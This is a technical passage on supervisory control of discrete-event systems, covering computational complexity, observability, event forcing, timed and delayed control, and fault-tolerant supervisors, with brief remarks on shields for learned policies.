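For a plant with m states and a specification with n, Ramadge and Wonham's method needs at most mn rounds, and the total work grows at worst in proportion to m²n². Hausmann and colleagues give bounds for a single diagram with s states and e events. The classical algorithm repeats a backward search up to s times, so its bound is proportional to s²e. Their game reduces this to the larger of s² and se. With ten million states and a hundred events, the bound falls from about 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁴.

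These bounds are polynomial in the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of components. In an example from Wonham and colleagues, ten machines with five states each have about ten million states together.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem altogether. *On the complexity of supervisory control design in the RW framework* (Gohari and Wonham, 2000) showed that a polynomial-time method is very unlikely to exist when the plant consists of many concurrent components or the rule combines many separate specifications. In general, a designer cannot avoid building a state space whose size is exponential in the number of components and specifications. Rohloff and Lafortune (2002) describe several of these problems as NP-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general method.

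Finding the smallest supervisor that enforces a rule is hard even for a plant with few components. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems*, showed that dynamic programming, a standard method of working backwards from outcomes, easily solves the basic problem when the supervisor sees every event. The problem becomes intractable if the supervisor must also have the fewest possible states. Ramadge and Wonham consider this a minor obstacle in many cases, because a clearly structured supervisor is probably more useful than a minimal one.

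These hardness results concern the worst case, and particular kinds of plant can be much easier. Ramadge and Wonham discuss a plant made of independent components, of which at most k may be in a critical state at once, for instance because they share k tools. A program can solve this problem in polynomial time by examining each component separately, without building the combined state space. If the components share even a single event, no polynomial-time method works in every case, although further restrictions on the shared events can make one possible.

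The most common remedy is modular design, which gives each requirement its own supervisor and enables an event only if all the supervisors enable it. For "this must never happen" rules, enforcing the largest enforceable part of every rule at once gives the largest enforceable part of the combined rule. In Ramadge and Wonham's factory, a single supervisor for all the requirements, which cover the buffer and the order of repairs, has 96 states and 302 transitions. A set of small supervisors, one of which only keeps the count of places described above, controls the factory in exactly the same way and is much easier to understand.

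Supervisors that enforce requirements about completing tasks can still block each other, and Wonham and colleagues point out that checking for such blocking can again take exponential effort. The same difficulty affects hierarchical design, in which a high-level supervisor works with a simplified model of the plant. To ensure that the detailed plant can carry out the high-level decisions, engineers may have to add so much detail to the simplified model that it becomes larger than the original.

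Another approach is to store the states more compactly with binary decision diagrams, which represent a set of states by a procedure for recognising its members instead of a list. Wonham and colleagues compare this to writing the number 123 in decimal digits instead of as 123 strokes. Binary decision diagrams often make large problems manageable, but the worst case is still exponential.

How much computation a modular design saves depends on how the engineer divides the plant. In *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses*, Baubekova, Goorden and colleagues (2025) arrange components in a tree and compute a supervisor for each group. They tested three arrangements on part of a production cell, in which a two-armed robot moves objects from a rotating table to a press. The model has six components and twelve requirements.

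An older arrangement needed supervisors with 18,118 states in total. Another treated one robot arm separately because it interacts with so many other components, which raised the total to 125,880 states, nearly all in a single group. The new method also treated the robot separately, but it looks for such highly connected components inside each group as well, and it reduced the total to 5,089. The combined supervisors are always safe, but if the requirements concern completing tasks, an engineer must still check that the supervisors don't block each other. Rohloff and Lafortune warn that checking a system module by module may save much more memory than time.

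### When the initial state is deleted

If the algorithm deletes the initial state, no supervisor can enforce the rule, or any part of it, from there. This happens if the switch on the buffer's machine is stuck in the on position, which makes "start" uncontrollable too. The algorithm deletes "overflow" and "working, full" as before, and then "idle, full", because "start" leads from there to "working, full". It then deletes "working, empty" and finally "idle, empty", the initial state.

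Reading the deletions in reverse gives the sequence "start, finish, start, finish", which no supervisor can stop. A larger buffer would make the sequence longer, but a supervisor still couldn't stop it, because the machine could fill any finite number of places before anyone removed a part.

If a rule can't be enforced, an engineer can weaken it, for instance by allowing surplus parts to fall into a tray, or assume that a troublesome event will not happen. In one version of Schmuck and colleagues' example, the plant starts in a state with no solution because a later uncontrollable event leads to a dead end. If that event is rare, such as one that happens only when the machine needs maintenance, an engineer could assume that the plant will take the other branch and design a supervisor for the winning states that follow. The supervisor is then guaranteed to enforce the rule only as long as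 that assumption holds.

The remaining option is to change the plant so that the supervisor can interrupt the sequence. A second switch that cuts the machine's power would do this, and so would a gate that keeps finished parts out of a full buffer. The same need arises in software. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, found that an AI agent can release new software safely only if a supervisor can still refuse some step after the rollout has started.

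## How observation, forcing and timing change the guarantee

The basic theorem assumes a supervisor that sees every event, acts at once and can only disable events. In practice, sensors miss some events and commands take time, so a supervisor can enforce fewer rules. Many supervisors can also make events happen, which lets them enforce more rules.

### Pasts that look the same

The theory also divides Σ into observable events, which a sensor reports to the supervisor, and unobservable ones. The two divisions are independent, so a supervisor may be able to lock a door without knowing whether anyone has opened it. Component faults are often unobservable, and the supervisor has to infer them from later events.

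The supervisor sees a string w as P(w), which is w without its unobservable events. If two strings look the same, the supervisor must make the same decision after both. Suppose the one-place buffer has no sensor, so "remove" is unobservable. The supervisor should disable "start" after "start, finish", when the buffer is full, and enable it after "start, finish, remove", when the buffer is empty. But it sees "start, finish" both times, so the only safe choice is to disable "start" in both cases. The machine then makes one part and never runs again.

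The stricter buffer rule, "disable start while the buffer is full", meets the controllability condition but lacks a property called observability. A specification K is observable if, for any two strings w and w′ in K̄ with P(w) = P(w′) and any controllable event σ,

if wσ ∈ K̄ and w′σ ∈ L(G), then w′σ ∈ K̄.

So if the rule allows σ after one past, it must also allow σ after every allowed past that looks the same, wherever σ is physically possible. In the example, w is "start, finish, remove", w′ is "start, finish" and σ is "start". Ramadge and Wonham give the corresponding theorem for a non-empty K that contains all prefixes of its own strings. A supervisor that sees only P(w) can enforce exactly K if and only if K is observable and meets the controllability condition.

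### Why there may be no single best supervisor

Consider a machine behind a guard door. The supervisor can lock the door and disable "start", but no sensor reports the event "open". The rule forbids starting the machine after someone has opened the door. To keep the example small, each event can happen only once, and nobody can open the door after the machine has started.

One safe supervisor locks the door and allows "start". Another leaves the door unlocked and permanently disables "start", and neither is stricter than the other. A supervisor that allowed everything permitted by either one would let someone open the door and then start the machine, so the union of two enforceable behaviours is not enforceable here.

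The earlier proof about unions fails because observability compares only look-alike pasts within the behaviour itself. With the door locked, no past contains "open", so nothing can be confused with the empty string, but the union adds a past that does contain it. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, call the ordinary test "myopic" for this reason. What a supervisor can infer also depends on its own earlier decisions. Cui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems*, define the supervisor's estimate as the set of states the plant could be in, given the observations, and note that disabling events makes this estimate more precise.

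A designer could settle for any safe supervisor that no other safe supervisor improves on. Wonham and colleagues say this helps little, because the designer would generally not know where to look for one. They also report that a program can check observability in polynomial time, but that no polynomial-time method can construct the supervisor, on the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution.

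### Restoring a best answer, at a price

Researchers have restored the single best answer by replacing observability with stronger properties that unions preserve. The oldest is normality. A specification that contains all its own prefixes is normal if

K = L(G) ∩ P⁻¹(P(K)),

where P⁻¹(P(K)) is the set of all strings that look like some string in K. In other words, any string that the plant can produce and that looks allowed must be allowed. The largest part of a rule that is both normal and controllable always exists.

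The drawback of normality is that the supervisor may never disable an unobservable event, because a string ending in that event looks the same as the string without it. In the guard door example, the supervisor therefore can't lock the door. The only normal solution is to leave it unlocked and never start the machine.

Ramadge and Wonham give a larger example, with two vehicles on a one-way track of four sections. The vehicles must never be in the same section. Stop lights control entry to sections 1, 2 and 4, and no detector reports entry to section 2. The model of the desired behaviour has 30 states and 40 transitions, and its largest normal and controllable part has 26 states and 32 transitions. Under the resulting supervisor, the second vehicle must wait at the station until the first reaches section 4, and the light before section 2 is never used. A supervisor that used this light could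 let the second vehicle into section 1 as soon as the first reached section 3, and hold it in section 1. Normality excludes this because the light controls entry to section 2, which the supervisor cannot observe.

Relative observability, which Cai and colleagues introduced, permits such supervisors. It uses the same test as observability, but checks look-alike pasts throughout a reference language fixed in advance, instead of only in the part under test. This makes the property hold for a union whenever it holds for each part. If the union allows σ after w, one of its parts does, and that part must allow σ after every look-alike past in the reference language. Cai and colleagues recommend the best behaviour under full observation as the reference. *Characterizations and Effective Computation of Supremal Relatively Observable Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2016) shows that, for finite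 automata, repeated deletion reaches the largest relatively observable and controllable part in finitely many steps.

Even with this property, the computation permanently disables "start" in the guard door example, because the reference language includes the history in which someone has opened the door. To get the supervisor that locks the door, an engineer must first forbid "open" in the rule itself. The engineer can then use the theory to confirm that this choice works, but not to find it in the first place.

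### Several supervisors with different views

In a large plant, the supervisors of a modular design may each have their own sensors and switches. The matching condition, co-observability, requires that whenever the rule forbids an event that could happen next, at least one supervisor that can disable the event can determine from its own observations that it is forbidden. The condition fails if each of those supervisors has the same observations for the current string as for some other string after which the rule allows the event. Ramadge and Wonham report that the supervisors can enforce a rule exactly if and only if it is both controllable and co-observable.

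Suppose one supervisor, at the machine, observes "start" and "finish" and can disable "start", while another, at the buffer, observes "finish" and "remove" but cannot disable "start". Together they observe every event, but only the supervisor at the buffer can track whether the buffer is full, and it cannot keep the machine from starting. Giving that supervisor its own switch to disable "start" solves the problem without a new sensor.

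Another remedy is to let the supervisors exchange messages. Wonham and colleagues write that designing such protocols has proved extremely difficult, because communication and control decisions affect each other. More observation does not always make states easier to tell apart.

If messages can also arrive late, the general problem is undecidable, according to a 2004 proof by Stavros Tripakis that Wonham and colleagues cite. This means no algorithm can determine in every case whether suitable supervisors exist. Undecidability is a harder limit than the exponential computation required for ordinary supervisor design, where a faster computer can at least handle somewhat larger problems. Tripakis's result applies when the arrangement of supervisors is unrestricted, and researchers have made progress on narrower versions.

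### Forcing an event

A forcible event is one that the supervisor can make happen before any other event, even an uncontrollable one. It need not be controllable itself. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* gives the example of landing a plane, which someone can force within, say, 15 minutes but nobody can prevent forever.

The paper relaxes the controllability condition to take account of this. After every string w in K̄, one of two things must now be true:

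- Every uncontrollable event that the plant can produce next leads to another string in K̄.
- K̄ contains w followed by at least one forcible event, and does not contain w followed by any event that is not forcible.

The second option excludes all other continuations because forcing one event prevents the others. The paper proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a supervisor to enforce a rule exactly. Any union of rules that meet the condition also meets it, so a largest enforceable part again exists.

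Suppose the supervisor can force "remove", for example with an arm that clears the buffer. The original buffer rule now passes unchanged. In the state "working, full", the only possible events are "remove", which the rule allows and the supervisor can force, and "finish", which the rule forbids. The supervisor can therefore let the machine start with a full buffer and force "remove" before the machine finishes.

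Forcing requires a small change to the deletion algorithm, which now deletes a state with a dangerous uncontrollable event only if no forcible event leads from there to a surviving state. For the buffer, it deletes only "overflow". The algorithm must also keep a list of the states that depend on forcing, since a later round may delete the state that the forced event leads to. The worst-case bound on the running time stays the same.

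The paper also applies forcing to a line of two machines that can break down, with a one-place buffer between them. The resulting supervisor forces the start of the second machine, which empties the buffer, and the repair of that machine. Starting a machine may well be quick enough to pre-empt the first machine's "finish", but a repair that takes an hour is not. The model has no durations, so it treats the two events alike.

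Forcing also complicates modular design, because two rules about what must never happen may no longer be enforceable together, even if each is enforceable separately. Suppose a part is about to arrive at a full buffer, and the supervisor can force either "remove" or "eject" to prevent overflow. Two rules forbid overflow, but one also forbids "eject" and the other also forbids "remove". The supervisor can enforce either rule alone by forcing the action it allows, but it can't enforce both because together they forbid both actions.

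If some events are also unobservable, the best answer disappears again. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* studies supervisors that can force events but not disable them. They must force the same events after all pasts that look the same, which can pre-empt harmless events. In the paper's example, the plant begins with one of two unobservable events, a or b. After b, the supervisor must force an event f to prevent a forbidden one. After a, forcing f would needlessly pre-empt a harmless event, but the supervisor can't tell a from b. One supervisor forces a at the start and then leaves the plant alone. Another lets either event happen and always forces f next. Neither allows everything the other does. (The paper's own second supervisor also forces b at the start, which is stricter than necessary.)

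### Forcing through a learned policy

*Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* mentions an arrangement in which a supervisor disables some events and a separate controller makes some of the remaining ones happen. A learned policy could serve as that controller, because it selects an action at every step. When the machine is working and the buffer is full, the supervisor could withdraw "start" and "wait", leaving the policy only "remove". A shield that replaces the policy's action with "remove" would have the same effect. If several forcible events are safe, the policy can choose among them.

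The policy then has no unsafe option, so the guarantee holds whatever the policy learned. If the supervisor leaves "wait" available, safety depends on whether training led the policy to choose "remove", and the theorem no longer applies.

Withdrawing "wait" also works only if the plant's state does not change while the policy decides. In a Markov decision process, nothing changes until the policy acts, but the order of operations within a step still matters. Suppose the buffer is full and a working machine has a one-in-five chance of finishing at each step. If the simulator empties the buffer before determining whether the machine finishes, "remove" always comes first. If it determines this before emptying the buffer, one in five of these steps ends in an overflow. A policy can therefore force events in a simulator that it could not force on a real machine.

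### The clock as an event

Timed models let us check whether a forced event will happen soon enough. Brandin and Wonham (1994), in *Supervisory control of timed discrete-event systems*, add a "tick" event to represent each tick of a global clock. Every other event has a lower bound, the number of ticks that must pass before it can happen, and an upper bound, its deadline, which may be infinite. *Control of Timed Discrete Event Systems with Ticked Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2019) explains that the model does not allow another tick while an event that has reached its deadline is still due.

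The supervisor can disable only events without a deadline. *Supervision Localization of Timed Discrete-Event Systems* (2013) explains that disabling an event usually means preventing it indefinitely, which would contradict a deadline. The supervisor can also hold back the clock event "tick", but only when a forcible event is possible. The forcible event then happens before the clock advances. If no forcible event is possible, time passes whatever the supervisor does, even though the theory formally classifies "tick" as controllable.

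Forcing is weaker in these models than in the untimed one. A forced event pre-empts the next clock tick but not other events that are possible before that tick. Suppose a job takes at least three ticks and the machine has just started with a full buffer. "Finish" cannot happen until the third tick, so the supervisor can let two ticks pass and force "remove" before the third. After the third tick, "finish" may come first. If the job had no minimum duration, forcing "remove" would never guarantee that it came before "finish". The untimed model assumed that guarantee, whereas here it depends on the job's minimum duration, which an engineer can measure.

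Brandin and Wonham show that a least restrictive supervisor still exists, but the model is larger because each state must also record a timer for every event. Rashidinejad, Reniers and Fabian (2021) give an algorithm that avoids counting ticks by working directly on models with real-valued clocks.

Timed supervisors can also conflict in a new way. One may need to disable "remove" because a person is reaching into the buffer, while another needs to force it before the next tick. Wonham and colleagues call supervisors "jointly coercive" if this conflict never happens.

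### Delay between a decision and its effect

A delayed command can make a controllable event temporarily uncontrollable. Suppose commands take two ticks to reach the buffer machine, and the supervisor cannot force "remove". If the supervisor waits until it observes "finish" before disabling "start", someone can start the machine again during those two ticks, while the buffer is full. The engineer has correctly listed "start" as controllable, but the supervisor can't prevent it until the command arrives.

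The supervisor can avoid the problem by deciding earlier. A job takes at least three ticks, so if the supervisor sends the command to disable "start" as soon as the job begins, the command will arrive before the buffer is full. Disabling "start" this early doesn't restrict the machine, because it can't start a second job while it is working. With a delay of four ticks, this approach would no longer be safe.

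*Networked Supervisory Control Synthesis of Timed Discrete-Event Systems* (2021) applies the same idea to commands that take effect a fixed number of ticks after the supervisor issues them. Its proof assumes that at least that many ticks pass before the first controllable event, so the first command has time to arrive.

The switch's default setting also matters. If the machine may start a job unless told otherwise, a late message can cause an overflow. If it needs new permission for every job, a late message can't cause an overflow, though it leaves the machine idle for longer.

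Sensor delays, command delays and the time a learned policy takes to choose an action all add up. In the timed buffer example, the policy must detect that the machine has started, choose "remove" and clear the buffer before the third tick. If that takes longer, the buffer can overflow even though the policy chose the right action.

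## What component faults take away from any supervisor

A delayed command makes a controllable event uncontrollable for a few ticks, but a broken component can make it uncontrollable permanently. If the contacts of the "start" switch weld together, the machine will start even when the supervisor sends the command to disable "start". *Fault-Tolerant Supervisory Control* (Moor, 2015) describes a fault as a sudden change in a system's behaviour that may harm its performance. An event-based model needs only one more event to represent such a change, and the plant follows different transitions after that event.

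### Three effects of a fault

The added event, usually written f, is uncontrollable, since no supervisor can prevent contacts from welding. It is usually unobservable too, because few components have a sensor that detects their failure.

The consequences of a fault f depend on which component has failed. Dai and Lin (2017), in *Coordination and Control of Distributed Discrete Event Systems*, model an actuator fault as the loss of control over one event, which moves from the controllable set Σc to the uncontrollable set Σu. Once the contacts have welded, the supervisor can no longer prevent "start", just as it already could not prevent "finish".

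Dai and Lin model a sensor fault as the loss of one reading. The event still happens, but the supervisor can no longer observe it. If the sensor for "remove" fails, the buffer machine stops for good, as in the earlier example without a sensor, but nothing overflows. Other sensor faults are dangerous, as an example below shows. A single broken cable can cause both kinds of loss if it carries both commands and readings.

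If a switch sticks in the off position, "start" can no longer happen, so the plant loses some of its strings. This cannot cause an overflow, but it may make a task impossible to complete.

### Why a fault never makes more rules enforceable

Suppose a fault enlarges the set of uncontrollable events from Σu to Σ′u and leaves the plant otherwise unchanged. If a specification K meets the controllability condition for Σ′u, then

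K̄Σu ∩ L(G) ⊆ K̄Σ′u ∩ L(G) ⊆ K̄,

so K meets the condition for Σu as well. Whatever a supervisor can enforce with the broken component, it could also have enforced with the healthy one. The largest enforceable part of a rule after the fault therefore lies inside the largest enforceable part before it. The practical reason is that a supervisor that manages without a switch can also manage with it, by leaving it on.

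The same argument applies to sensors. Two pasts that look the same through all the sensors still look the same when one sensor is missing, so a rule that passes the observability test without that sensor also passes it with all of them.

A fault can never increase what a supervisor can achieve, but sometimes it takes nothing away, as when the buffer's supervisor loses control of "remove", which it never disables.

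### The buffer with a switch that can stick

If "start" is outside the supervisor's control from the beginning, the deletion algorithm removes all four ordinary states of the buffer system in four rounds, as the earlier calculation showed. A real switch works for a while and then sticks. To model this, give each state two versions, one with a healthy switch and one with a stuck switch. An uncontrollable event "stick" leads from each healthy version to the stuck one. The algorithm then deletes the following states after removing "overflow":

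| Round | Deleted with the switch stuck | Deleted with the switch healthy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | working, full | working, full |
| 2 | idle, full | none |
| 3 | working, empty | idle, full |
| 4 | idle, empty | working, empty |
| 5 | none | idle, empty |

The fifth round removes the initial state, in which the machine is idle, the buffer is empty and the switch works. So if the switch might stick, even if it never actually does, no supervisor that can only disable events can guarantee the rule.

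The answer changes if the fault can happen only at certain times. Suppose the contacts can weld only while the machine is working and current flows through them. The healthy "idle, empty" state then remains, because no uncontrollable event is possible there, but the healthy "working, empty" state is deleted because "stick" leads from it to a state already deleted. The supervisor can therefore guarantee that the buffer never overflows only by disabling "start" forever, so the machine is never used.

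A shield that worked by taking "start" out of a learned policy's options would face the same problem. A supervisor able to force "remove" in time could still prevent the overflow.

### Detecting a fault before it causes harm

An engineer who finds "never use the machine" unacceptable might prefer to run it normally and intervene once something breaks, which requires a way to detect the fault. *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) traces the theory of fault detection for these models to work with Ford and Johnson Controls in the early 1990s. Both companies had systems with few sensors, and in heating and ventilation systems the faulty parts were also hard to reach. One early model covered a heating system with six components, including a valve, a pump and a boiler, but only two sensors, for flow and pump pressure. The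 faults were abrupt, such as a valve sticking open or a pump getting stuck on. The researchers expected other methods to handle gradual faults, such as slow sensor drift.

Meera Sampath and colleagues published the standard definition in 1995. Let L be the behaviour of the system under supervision, faults included. The fault f is diagnosable if there is a number n such that, for every string s in L that ends with f and every continuation t of at least n events,

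if w ∈ L and P(w) = P(st), then w contains f.

In other words, within n events of the fault, no fault-free explanation of the observations remains. A program called a diagnoser lists the states the plant could be in and records for each whether the fault has occurred. It reports the fault when every state on the list is faulty. Engineers can check diagnosability beforehand by searching for two strings that look the same, one without the fault and one that continues indefinitely after it. As Lafortune and colleagues recount, two groups independently showed in the early 2000s that this check takes polynomial time.

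Diagnosability alone does not ensure safety, because the fault may cause harm within the n events allowed for detecting it. In *Safe diagnosability for fault-tolerant supervision of discrete-event systems*, Paoli and Lafortune (2005) therefore also require that the fault be detected before any forbidden sequence of events occurs.

Dai and Lin give a small example in which a sensor fault breaks this requirement. The plant has three events, a, b and c, and the supervisor can disable a and c. Event c is safe after a alone, but not after a and then b. For instance, a could be opening a hatch, b a sensor reading that someone has reached inside, and c closing the hatch. If the sensor works, the supervisor disables c as soon as it observes b. If the sensor has failed, the supervisor observes only a and leaves c enabled, so the hatch may close on someone's arm. Even then, the supervisor has observed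 only "a, c", the same sequence it would observe if nobody had reached inside.

The supervisor could avoid this by never relying on the sensor. It would then have to disable c after every a, so the hatch would stay open. Dai and Lin note that, in general, designing a supervisor to work without the sensor from the start protects against the sensor's failure but presumably restricts the system more.

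The buffer's stuck switch poses a different difficulty. The fault is not diagnosable, because the events look normal forever if someone always empties the buffer before the machine restarts. But those runs are harmless, and before any overflow the machine must first start while the buffer is full and "start" is disabled, which proves that the switch has stuck. Dai and Lin's condition for sensor faults covers such cases because it requires detection only in runs that lead to harm.

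Even so, detection does not help here, because by the time the supervisor observes the unexpected "start", the next "finish" will cause an overflow, and the supervisor cannot disable "finish".

### A controllable event between detection and harm

Paoli, Sartini and Lafortune (2008), in *A fault tolerant architecture for supervisory control of discrete event systems*, named the missing property safe controllability. A system has it if two conditions hold:

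- The system is safe diagnosable, so the supervisor always detects the fault before a forbidden sequence occurs.
- Every continuation from detection to a forbidden sequence contains a controllable event that the supervisor can disable.

The 2008 definition, as worded, is slightly stricter than the second condition because it requires a controllable event before the forbidden sequence begins. The test in the same paper also accepts a controllable event within the sequence, and the paper's example depends on this. The looser version makes more sense, since disabling any event in the sequence prevents it from being completed.

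In the test, the supervisor disables everything it can from the moment of detection, so only uncontrollable events can still occur. The system passes if no possible string of these events contains a forbidden sequence. The buffer fails because of the single string "finish". A gate between the machine and the buffer would change the result, because the supervisor could keep the gate shut after the unexpected start.

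The paper's example is a pump that draws fluid from a tank and must never run against closed valves. In normal operation, the supervisor repeatedly opens the main valve, starts the pump, stops the pump and closes the valve. The main valve can stick closed. No sensor detects this directly, but a pressure sensor takes a reading with every event. If the reading shows excess pressure when the supervisor commands the valve to open, the valve has not opened.

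The diagnoser is then certain of the fault before the pump starts. The supervisor can disable "start", so the system is safe controllable. Without the pressure reading, opening a healthy valve and trying to open a stuck one would look the same to the supervisor, which would start the pump in both cases.

### Switching to a degraded rule

Stopping the pump prevents the accident but leaves the plant idle. Paoli and colleagues therefore switch to another supervisor after detection. Their design works as follows:

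1. The normal supervisor runs the plant while the diagnoser watches the same events.
2. When the diagnoser becomes certain of a fault, it triggers an interrupt, which disables the dangerous controllable event and switches off the normal supervisor.
3. A new supervisor takes over, built for the states in which the plant could be at that moment. It enforces a rule written for the damaged plant, which may demand less than the original.

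In the pump example, the new supervisor opens a safety valve and then repeats the old cycle with a backup valve. Paoli and colleagues call a system "active fault tolerant" if a suitable supervisor exists for each situation in which the diagnoser can first become certain. Paoli, Sartini and Lafortune later published the design in a journal article, *Active fault tolerant control of discrete event systems using online diagnostics* (2011).

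The dangerous period is between the fault and its detection. Moor (2016), in *A discussion of fault-tolerant supervisory control in terms of formal languages*, points out that a supervisor designed for an undamaged plant is then controlling a damaged one. The pump stays safe during this period because the pressure reading arrives one event before the pump could start, but a design with a slower sensor might not be safe.

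Someone also has to write the degraded rule, which sets how much worse a damaged plant is allowed to perform. Moor observes that this is hard to state formally, because models of this kind usually come from a verbal description of the plant and not from physical laws. If the rule is too strict, there may be no supervisor that can enforce it, and a lenient rule may allow behaviour that the operators would never have accepted.

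### One supervisor for every case

An alternative is to put the healthy plant, the fault and the damaged plant into one model and run the ordinary algorithm on it. *Fault-Tolerant Control of Discrete Event Systems based on Fault-Accommodating Models* (Wittmann, Richter and Moor) treats the fault as an uncontrollable, unobservable event and computes one supervisor for the whole model, with no diagnoser and no switch. According to the manual for their software, *Fault-Tolerant Control* (Wittmann and Moor, 2013), the engineer need not ask whether detection will come too late, because the algorithm either guarantees the rule or reports that there is no solution.

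One of their examples is a machine that makes products A and B in turn. After a fault, an order for A may produce a B or nothing, and the supervisor must then never order A again. The fault is not diagnosable by the usual tests, but a suitable supervisor exists. If an order for A produces a B, the supervisor orders only B from then on.

A larger example, also tried at a Siemens test facility, has two conveyor belts that merge into one. Each belt has a stopper that holds workpieces back. Normally, once a workpiece has passed either stopper, the supervisor holds back all others until a sensor beyond the merge point detects it. If the first stopper sticks open, it can no longer hold workpieces back. The supervisor then uses the second stopper to hold back the other belt's workpieces until a workpiece from the broken stopper has had time to clear the area.

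This works because the second stopper is closer to the merge point and the first stopper's sensor still works. The plant model has 63 states, and the resulting supervisor has 81.

Mulahuwaish and Leduc (2023) also avoid detection and switching in *Fault-tolerant supervisory control with permanent faults*, using an approach they first developed for faults that come and go.

The combined design can be much more cautious before the fault. Moor and Schmidt, in *Fault-Tolerant Control of Discrete-Event Systems with Lower-Bound Specifications*, describe a machine with two tools, A and B, in which tool A can break. The algorithm produces a supervisor that never uses tool A, even if the tool would last for years, because it might break during a job and make the job impossible to finish as ordered. Similarly, the buffer machine whose contacts could weld only while it was working was never used.

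*The Controllability Prefix for Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, by Moor and Schmidt, describes the same problem with a tool that wears out and makes low-quality parts, where no sensor detects the wear. In both examples, no factory owner would want the supervisor, even though it obeys the original rule.

Moor and Schmidt relax the rule just enough that the supervisor may use tool A as long as the original rule can still be met if all goes well. Only an uncontrollable event may remove that possibility. In the example, this happens only if tool A breaks during a job and the job then continues. The supervisor signals the failure to a higher-level controller and afterwards accepts only jobs for tool B.

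Relaxing the rule means that one job may go wrong, which is acceptable if the result is a badly finished part. If the uncontrollable event were a collision with a person, the engineer would have to keep the strict rule and leave the tool unused.

Moor shows that switching supervisors after detecting a fault is no more powerful than using a single supervisor. The normal supervisor, the diagnoser and the replacement supervisor together form one larger supervisor, which the combined model also covers. If the combined algorithm avoids tool A, no switching design can use the tool and still guarantee the same rule. The switching design can leave normal operation unchanged because it only has to satisfy a weaker rule after the fault. Under that weaker rule, the combined algorithm can allow the tool as well.

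Moor also warns that, in the combined model, a supervisor might disable every useful event and still count as nonblocking. The nonblocking property requires only that the plant can still complete its task, even if it can do so only after the fault f occurs. Moor therefore adds the requirement that the task be achievable without any further fault.

Another design, called fault hiding, keeps the original controller running after the fault. A separate unit sits between the controller and the plant, translates the controller's commands into ones that the damaged plant can carry out, and sends back the events that a healthy plant would have produced. According to Moor, this can work for any controller that solves the original problem, including one that has no formal model.

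A learned policy could be such a controller, since fault hiding would keep it from facing situations its training never covered. But the guarantee assumes that the controller always follows the original rule on a fault-free plant. Scoring well in training is not enough to meet that assumption, though adding a shield that keeps the policy within the rule might be.

### When an actuator fails during a run

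The comparison of Σu and Σ′u assumes that the fault is present from the start, but in practice an actuator fails after some string w has already occurred. The plant's state at that moment determines whether a supervisor can still keep it safe. Dai and Lin give the exact condition under which a supervisor can do so, assuming that the fault is permanent and that the supervisor detects it immediately.

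Let η be the event that the supervisor can no longer prevent, so that η now counts as uncontrollable. A supervisor that keeps the plant safe from the state after w onward exists if and only if every string of uncontrollable events that the plant can produce from that state is safe.

If one of the strings is unsafe, no supervisor can interrupt it. If all are safe, a supervisor can disable every remaining controllable event, leaving only safe strings. Such a supervisor may be useless in practice because it blocks everything it can, but its existence proves that safe supervision is possible.

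In the buffer system, losing control of "start" fails this test in every state, because "start" and "finish" can alternate until the buffer overflows. Losing control of "remove" passes the test under the normal supervisor. For instance, the only uncontrolled continuation from "working, empty" is "finish, remove", after which the machine stays idle.

To get a less drastic supervisor, Dai and Lin compute one in advance for each actuator that might fail, as if that actuator had never worked. When the fault occurs, the matching supervisor can take over if it would have allowed everything that has happened so far. Otherwise, the replacement has to be computed during operation. Dai and Lin prefer this to preparing for all such cases in advance because that preparation can take exponential effort, whereas known methods can compute each decision in polynomial time as events arrive.

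When several actuators can fail in any order, Dai and Lin require the test to succeed with every vulnerable actuator event treated as uncontrollable after the first fault. This means that after one switch fails, the supervisor must act as if all the others could fail at any moment.

The subsystems in their work also share a common rule. A damaged subsystem may break this rule even while it obeys its own safety rule, so the healthy subsystems may have to restrict themselves to compensate. Suitable restrictions exist exactly when the common rule holds with every subsystem disabling every action it can.

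Much depends on the assumption that faults are detected immediately. Dai and Lin justify it on the grounds that the supervisor can observe the actuator's events both before and after the fault. But even when "start" is observable, the supervisor cannot detect a stuck switch until the machine starts despite an order not to, which is too late to protect the buffer. The condition fits equipment that checks its own switches better than equipment whose faults become apparent only when it malfunctions.

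### Inputs that push in the wrong direction

Motors and thrusters can take a range of values instead of being simply on or off. Jean-Baptiste Bouvier and Melkior Ornik study systems in which some of these inputs escape the controller and may take any value in their range, which they call a loss of control authority. They assume that the controller can still measure what the lost inputs are doing. The simplest model is

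ẋ = Bu + Cw,

where x is the position, ẋ the velocity, u the inputs that the controller still has and w the lost ones. Every input lies between −1 and 1. The column bᵢ of the matrix B is the velocity that the remaining input i contributes at full strength, and the column cⱼ of C is the same for the lost input j. The controller can still reach any target, whatever the lost inputs do, if and only if

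Σᵢ |d · bᵢ| > Σⱼ |d · cⱼ| for every direction d ≠ 0.

The left side is the greatest speed that the remaining inputs can produce along d, and the right side is the greatest speed that the lost inputs can produce against d. If the inequality fails in some direction, the lost inputs can hold constant values that cancel or outweigh everything the controller does, and the system makes no progress in that direction. If it holds in every direction, the controller can cancel Cw exactly and still have speed left to move the system in any direction, because the velocities available to the controller form a convex set and the inequality places every velocity −Cw strictly inside it.

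A carriage on a rail has three motors, and its speed is the sum of their contributions, each between −1 and 1 metre per second. With all three working, it covers 12 metres in 4 seconds. If one motor runs at full speed in the wrong direction, the other two can still move the carriage forward at 1 metre per second, and the same trip takes 12 seconds. If the carriage had only two motors and one failed this way, the other could hold it still but could not move it forward. A dead motor would do less damage, since the other could still drive the carriage at 1 metre per second.

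In two dimensions, the number of spare motors is not enough to determine whether a controller can compensate for losing one. Suppose a platform has one motor for each axis, with columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a weaker diagonal motor with column (0.5, 0.5). The controller can compensate for losing the diagonal motor. It cannot compensate for losing the first-axis motor, because the other two can contribute at most 0.5 along that axis, where as much as 1 may be needed.

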